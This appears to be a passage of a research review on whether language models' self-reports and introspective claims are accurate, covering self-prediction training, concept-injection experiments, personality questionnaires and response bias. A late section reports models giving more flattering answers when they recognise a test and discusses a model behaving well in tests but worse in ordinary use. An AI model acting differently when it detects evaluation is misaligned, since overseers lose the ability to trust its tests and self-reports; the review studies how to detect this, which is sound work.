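### Do these results conflict?

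The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different tasks and a model can be good at one and bad at another. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model does something across many situations. *Looking Inward* asked about a single reply, and the explanation study asked models to justify an answer they had given.

Blandfort and Pawar tested this by repeating the training from *Looking Inward* on four models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting features of its next reply, such as the second word, rose from 46% to 74%. The correlation for its self-reports about behavior across situations barely changed, from .18 to .19. The other three models also improved clearly on single replies but little or not at all on general behavior.

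Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a network partly works out its reply while it reads a prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. Under this hypothesis, a rate across many situations isn't present anywhere in the network while it processes one question, so the model could learn the rate as a fact but couldn't find it by examining itself.

It can't be the whole explanation. When models saw the exact test items, they forecast their behavior on one item at a time, and the researchers averaged the forecasts afterward. If a model could work out its reply to each item, its forecasts should have been accurate. They were only moderately accurate, and the training on single replies didn't reliably improve them. The outcomes may have been harder to foresee than a second word. To forecast whether it will give way to a user, for instance, a model has to predict its first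 answer, the user's objection and its reaction to that objection. In the airline test, it has to predict a long exchange.

The advantage in explanations may not require a model to examine itself, either. Suppose one model gives a lot of weight to age in diagnosing heart disease, and another gives more to cholesterol. Each will tend to mention its favored factor when it explains a diagnosis, and the same factor will influence its next diagnosis. The first model's explanation will then predict that model's behavior better than the second model's explanation would, even if both models are only stating their beliefs about heart disease. The study can't rule out this similarity problem, because its substitute explanations all came from different model families. A comparison with a nearly identical model would be a better test.

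A user who wants to predict a decision can mostly ignore the source of the advantage, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to trust what a model says about its inner workings.

### Reports of inner states

People usually accept someone's word about hunger or worry. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger as an example of privileged access. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while others have to infer it from your face or your words. Vazire's prediction that people judge their own anxiety better than their friends do also depends on privileged access. Researchers have to establish that a language model has such access before they can rely on it.

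A model's apparent access to its own temperature setting can be misleading. An earlier study found that a model could tell from a sentence it had just written whether its temperature was high or low. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) gave other models the same prompt and sentence and asked them to judge the temperature. According to Aoki and colleagues' summary of the results, the model that wrote the sentence was no more accurate than the other models. It judged by style, tending to report a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting.

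Temperature has a known value, but most inner states have no such record, and no behavior settles whether a report of one is true. If a model says a task worries it and then writes cautiously, it may be in some worried state, or its training data may associate such statements with caution. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey creates a state whose content the researchers know. Lindsey requires that the state cause the report internally, so a model that works out its state by rereading its own output doesn't count. The model should also register that it has the state, not just produce a word related to it. If an experimenter stimulates a network to produce the word "love", and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it hasn't necessarily noticed the state.

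In the main experiment, Lindsey told Claude models that someone might inject a "thought" into their processing, and asked whether they noticed one. In one trial, the injected pattern came from text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer. At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They also added details that nobody can check, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

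In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when the researchers also inserted the pattern for bread into the model's processing of the earlier text, it accepted the word as its own choice. The model's report of its intention was grounded, in that it depended on the model's internal state, but it was false because the researchers had changed that state.

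*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied where the ability to detect inserted concepts comes from in open-weight models. Before post-training, Gemma 3 27B reported detecting a concept about as often when none had been inserted (42% of trials) as when one had (about 40%). After post-training, it never reported a concept when none had been inserted, and it still detected some of the insertions. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training on examples of good answers alone.

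The researchers also traced part of the mechanism. Some features of the network promote the answer "no" by default. An inserted pattern can activate other features that suppress these default ones, and the model then outputs "yes". Naming the concept depends mostly on different parts of the network, so a model can detect that something is unusual without identifying it.

Post-training also makes models less likely to report what they detect. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. A denial from the altered model is therefore stronger evidence that no thought was inserted. If half of all trials contain an inserted thought, a "no" from the ordinary model lowers the probability of one only from 50% to 47%, because that model answers "no" in almost every trial.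 A "no" from the altered model lowers it to about 28%. A "yes" from the ordinary model is strong evidence of an inserted thought, since it made no false claims in these trials.

These models therefore have some access to their internal states, but the conditions were artificial. The models had advance information about what kind of thing to look for, and the researchers chose patterns and strengths that worked. Aoki and colleagues gave four models a harder task, which was to control an internal state instead of reporting it. The models repeated a fixed sentence 50 times and received a score after each repetition. The score depended on their internal activity, for example on how positive the sentence appeared to be inside the network. An outsider who read the whole conversation could not have worked out what was being rewarded.

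The models showed no reliable control. In one of the main comparisons, the internal measure of positivity rose over the session, and the models described the sentence as positive more often. Both happened whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. Without the other two conditions, the rise under positive scoring would have looked like control. A model that can't control a state may still be able to report it, just as people can report a headache they can't stop.

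None of these experiments can check a model's report that it is worried or enjoys a task. Researchers can insert the pattern for "bread" because they can derive it from text about bread. A pattern derived from text about worry would represent the topic of worry, so a model that detected it would show only that it had detected the topic.

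## Which assumptions about people fail for models?

When Vazire and Mehl compared students' self-ratings with four days of recordings, they could assume that the student who filled in the questionnaire was the same individual who wore the recorder on another day. They could also assume that the 79 students were not near-copies of one another and that nobody had trained them to give particular answers. Researchers who study models can't take any of this for granted. A better design can fix some of these problems, but others limit what any study can conclude.

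### What does "I" refer to?

Human studies assume that each target is one lasting individual. With a model, a statement such as "I rarely refuse harmless requests" could refer to several things, and each needs a different record to check it:

| What "I" might refer to | What would make the statement true |
|---|---|
| The weights, the learned numbers that every copy of a model shares | Few refusals across many prompts and system prompts |
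| The weights with one company's system prompt | Few refusals in that company's product |
| An assigned character | Few refusals while the model plays that character |
| The current conversation | Few refusals in this conversation |
| A product name that outlasts each version | Few refusals by whichever version is running now |

Researchers disagree about what counts as the individual in a language model. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary, or a population from which each prompt draws a different individual. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. On that view, every new conversation has a new target, so a self-report from one conversation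 is at best a prediction about a similar entity in the next. *The Artificial Self* describes several coherent ways to draw the boundary of the individual, including around the single running instance, the model or the persona.

Training can change what a model says "I" refers to, so asking the model won't settle the question. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to take "I" to mean their weights, a single instance, the whole model family, a goal or a preference. Each definition came with criteria for when that self persists and when it ends.

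*The Quine Test* (2026) found that fresh instances of a model kept its measured preferences better on average than other models did, whether or not they had read a description of it. So something stable carries over between conversations, and a self-report can be about that. The experiment couldn't show whether this stable thing belongs to the model or to a character the model plays by default. The distinction matters little for predicting behavior, provided users meet the same character.

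Researchers can avoid much of the confusion by naming the target in the question, for example "in new conversations with no system prompt", and checking the answer under those conditions. They also need to record the exact model version. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave ten commercial models a personality questionnaire on April 15, 2026 and risk tasks on May 27. A student changes little in six weeks, but a developer can replace a model in that time under the same name. The paper lists full model identifiers, including one for a preview version of Gemini that has since been retired.

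### Few models, and many of them related

Correlations across people also rely on many independent targets. The 25 models in Contreras's study are a fairly large sample for this field, but a correlation of .30 across 25 independent targets has a 95% confidence interval from about −.11 to .62. A study needs about 85 independent targets for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of that size.

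Models from one developer often share training text and methods, so they aren't independent. Contreras used four models from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google, two from DeepSeek and one each from 13 other developers. Suppose self-reports correlate ρx between models of the same family, and behavior correlates ρy. When self-reports and behavior are only weakly related, N models are worth roughly this many independent ones:

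effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρx × ρy)

Here m is the size of the family that the average model belongs to, which is about 2.0 in Contreras's sample. If ρx and ρy were both .80, the 25 models would be equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and the interval around .30 would widen to about −.25 to .70. If the 25 models came from five developers with five models each, they would be equivalent to only seven.

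Similarity between developers reduces the number further. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of demographic bias, the smaller models' self-reports correlated .74 with one another on average but only .35 with the models' own behavior.

Collecting more models is of limited help. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from only 49 families. Differences between models made up 3% of the variance in scores, which left little variation for any measure of behavior to correlate with.

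Researchers can at least check whether one model family is responsible for a result. When Contreras left out each developer in turn, no correlation of .20 or more between self-reports and ratings changed sign. But the verbosity factor depended heavily on OpenAI's four models. Without them, its pattern of items had a similarity of only .61 to the original, where .95 counts as equivalent. Verbosity was also the only trait on which self-reports seemed to match people's ratings, so the evidence for that exception is weaker than it appears.

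Studying one model in depth is often a better remedy. Researchers can put a single model in thousands of situations and correlate its forecasts with its behavior across them, however many other models exist. The result applies only to that model, but that may be enough for a developer deciding whether to trust its own model's self-reports. A developer could also train variants of one model to differ in caution, without teaching them to describe themselves differently, and test whether their self-reports differed too. The variants would be closely related, but the developer would have created the difference between them, much as researchers in a drug trial create the difference between its groups.

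### Does a question mean the same thing to a model?

A questionnaire can compare two groups only if its items work the same way in both, a property called measurement invariance. If w is the true level of a trait, x the answers and v the group, then the distribution of answers F must satisfy:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Two respondents with the same level of a trait should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. This might fail for "I like to go to parties" when the respondent is a model, which has no body and so can't go to one.

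Sühr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that more than a million people had answered online. It includes opposite statements, along the lines of "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". Researchers reverse the score on the second statement, so someone who rates both 4 out of 5 scores 4 for extraversion on the first and 2 (6 − 4) on the second. The 2-point gap measures a tendency to agree regardless of what the statement says. The average gap was close to zero in people, 0.6 in GPT-4 and up to 1.5 in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's gap was larger than those of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

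The researchers then had each model answer a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different characters. People's answers to these items sort into five groups, one for each Big Five trait. No model's answers sorted cleanly, even though the usual reliability statistic reached .94 for Llama 2 and .92 for GPT-4. The researchers also tested a structure that divides each trait into three narrower parts. On a fit index where .95 is acceptable, people's answers scored .90 and the best model's scored .61.

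People also fell short of the standard. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that questionnaires often fail invariance tests even between human populations, so such tests are too strict for judging how well a model simulates people. This is a good reason not to treat .95 as a pass mark, but it doesn't explain why models agreed with opposite statements so much more than people did.

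GPT-4 and its contemporaries are now old, but the problem has outlasted them. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. They treated each answer on the five-point scale as a mixture of trait and bias:

answer = 3 + k × (trait − 3) + bias + error

Here k is +1 for a statement that indicates the trait and −1 for its opposite. A high trait level raises the answers to one kind of statement and lowers the answers to the other, while bias moves both in the same direction. If F is a model's average answer to statements that indicate the trait and R its average answer to the opposites, the two parts can be separated:

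trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

Suppose a model averages 4.5 on statements like "I worry about things" and 3.9 on statements like "I keep my cool". Its trait estimate is 3.3, barely above the middle, and its bias is 1.2. The model would have scored as very anxious on a questionnaire made only of the worry statements and as relaxed on one made only of the calm statements.

Bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, depending on the trait, and for 9–16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number to every item. Some models leaned toward the low end of the scale and others toward the high end, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the bias. The commercial models were less biased than the rest but more biased than people overall. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, so the percentages describe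 small models better than the best current ones.

Bias also makes a poor questionnaire look reliable. Models' answers had reliabilities of .85 to .96 when nearly all the items were keyed in the same direction, but reliability fell to about zero when the items were balanced.

Behavioral tasks have the same weakness, so they aren't automatically a sound criterion. If option B is always the riskier lottery, a model that favors the letter B will appear to seek risk. Validating a task on people, as Yang and colleagues did, won't reveal this habit if the people don't have it. Researchers need to balance the items, switch the option labels, and check that the two halves give similar scores.

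Rewriting the items for models helps only partly. Zierahn and colleagues found that Big Five items adapted for models could describe them adequately, while the original human items could not. But four of the five traits correlated at .92 or more in the models' answers, which made them almost indistinguishable. Even Contreras's items, written for models, left the boldness and verbosity scales with few reversed statements. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that models' answer profiles were harder to match to the right model across languages than within one. Researchers should therefore check an English self-report separately before applying it to conversations in Spanish.

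### Where human questionnaires have held up

The strongest evidence for using human questionnaires on models comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires and 11 tests of related qualities, such as aggression and creativity. Every model answered under 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes") with varied instructions and answer formats.

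Before post-training, Llama 2's scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires were unrelated. For GPT-4o and the largest version of Google's Flan-PaLM, the two scores correlated .90 on average. Correlations between different traits were lower, as Campbell and Fiske's rules require, by about .50. For the larger post-trained models, trait scores also mostly correlated with the other tests as they do in people. For example, agreeable characters scored lower on aggression.

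The researchers then had four models write social media posts in character, using 2,250 prompts that gave each character a set level of a trait, from extremely low to extremely high. A separate program rated the personality expressed in the posts. Its ratings correlated .67 on average with the characters' questionnaire scores, compared with .38 in research on people.

This is good evidence that a capable model can play a described character consistently in both questionnaires and short pieces of writing. But as with Zou and colleagues' chatbots, the assigned description could have shaped both without the model having any self-knowledge. The comparison with .38 is also uneven, because nobody had assigned extreme personalities to the people. The study also didn't test whether one model's scores can be compared with another's.

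The findings are compatible with those of Sühr and colleagues because total scores on two questionnaires can rise and fall together even if the items don't sort into five distinct groups. The two teams also used different questionnaires and mostly different models, and Sühr and colleagues suggest that either could have contributed to the differing results.

### When a developer has trained the answer

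A developer can come close to changing a model's answer to a particular question without changing anything else about the model. Nobody can do this to a person, although people do learn to describe themselves partly from parents, friends and job interviews.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) traces where self-descriptions enter a model's training. The phrase "As an AI language model" appeared 0.21 times per billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Dolma, a large collection of text for initial training. In a set of example conversations used for post-training, it appeared about 2,025 times per billion, nearly 10,000 times as often. The paper also found that, before post-training, the open model OLMo assigned slightly higher probability to statements about its own mental states than to matching statements about others'. After training on example conversations, this pattern reversed. The comparison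 used only ten sets of sentences, but it suggests that how readily a model ascribes thoughts or feelings to itself depends partly on which examples its developer chose.

Training a model to describe itself in a certain way can make its self-reports agree with users' ratings even when both are inaccurate. Suppose two developers sell assistants that each refuse 20% of borderline requests. One developer advertises its assistant as bold and trains it to call itself bold, while the other advertises its assistant as cautious and trains it to call itself cautious. Users who have read the advertisements may rate the assistants accordingly. The self-reports and the ratings will then agree that one assistant is more cautious, even though both refuse at the same rate.

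Researchers can detect this mistake by comparing the self-report with an independent record of behavior. They can also ask about habits that developers had no reason to train answers about, and search the training data for self-descriptions when the data are public. A more direct test is to change a model's behavior using examples that never mention the model, then check whether its self-report changes to match. Training a model on its own measured record, as Blandfort and Pawar did, at least rewards correct answers, although the record can go out of date.

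### Does a model behave the same when nobody is testing it?

Vazire and Mehl's students knew they were in a study, but they couldn't tell when the recorder was on. A model receives a test as text, and details in that text, such as a tidy dilemma or an implausible company, can reveal that it is a test.

Salecha and colleagues found that models give more flattering answers when a personality test is easy to recognize, and Contreras's review of that work adds that the effect was larger in more capable models. These findings are about self-reports, so they don't establish how much models change their behavior in behavioral tests. If models do change it, a model could give a flattering self-report, behave well in the test that checks it, and behave worse in ordinary use.

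Psychologists reduce this risk with unobtrusive measurement, recording behavior without signaling when anyone is watching. For a model, the closest equivalent is scoring a sample of real conversations afterward, with users' permission. If privacy concerns prevent this, researchers can build tests from realistic requests and have independent raters guess which prompts are tests. They can then compare the model's behavior on prompts that look like tests with its behavior on other prompts about the same subjects. If the model gave way to users in 10% of the disputes that looked like tests and 30% of the rest, a self-report of 10% would be accurate only for the apparent tests. This comparison could still miss clues that the model detects and the raters don't.

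### What can researchers do with models but not with people?

Answering a questionnaire can affect how a student responds in later sessions, so psychologists compare groups of different people, or wait and hope that the effect wears off. With a model, a researcher can start a new conversation for each answer, as Contreras did for about 258,000 answers. But real conversations have a history, and a model's behavior at the start of one may not represent its behavior an hour later.

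A researcher can also replay a situation with one thing changed. Kocielnik and colleagues did this by removing the questionnaire from the conversation while keeping the temperature, random seed and system prompt the same. Meyer and colleagues repeated their analysis under ten conditions, varying whether earlier items were visible, how they extracted the answers and the order of the options. In all ten, the more balanced the questionnaire was, the less consistent models' answers looked, so none of these choices alone can explain the result.

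A model can serve as its own control group because it can be copied. One copy can answer the questionnaire, another can do the task, and a third can do both. But even a thousand copies count as one target, so they reduce the noise in that model's scores without easing the shortage of models.

Finally, researchers can sometimes look inside a model. For seven of his 25 models, Contreras could read the probability of each possible answer. Scores calculated from these probabilities correlated .999 on average with scores from 30 separate runs, so reading the probabilities could replace most of the repeated runs. Experiments that insert or remove internal patterns require access to the weights, which outside researchers usually have only for open models. Developers of closed commercial models can run such experiments on their own systems.
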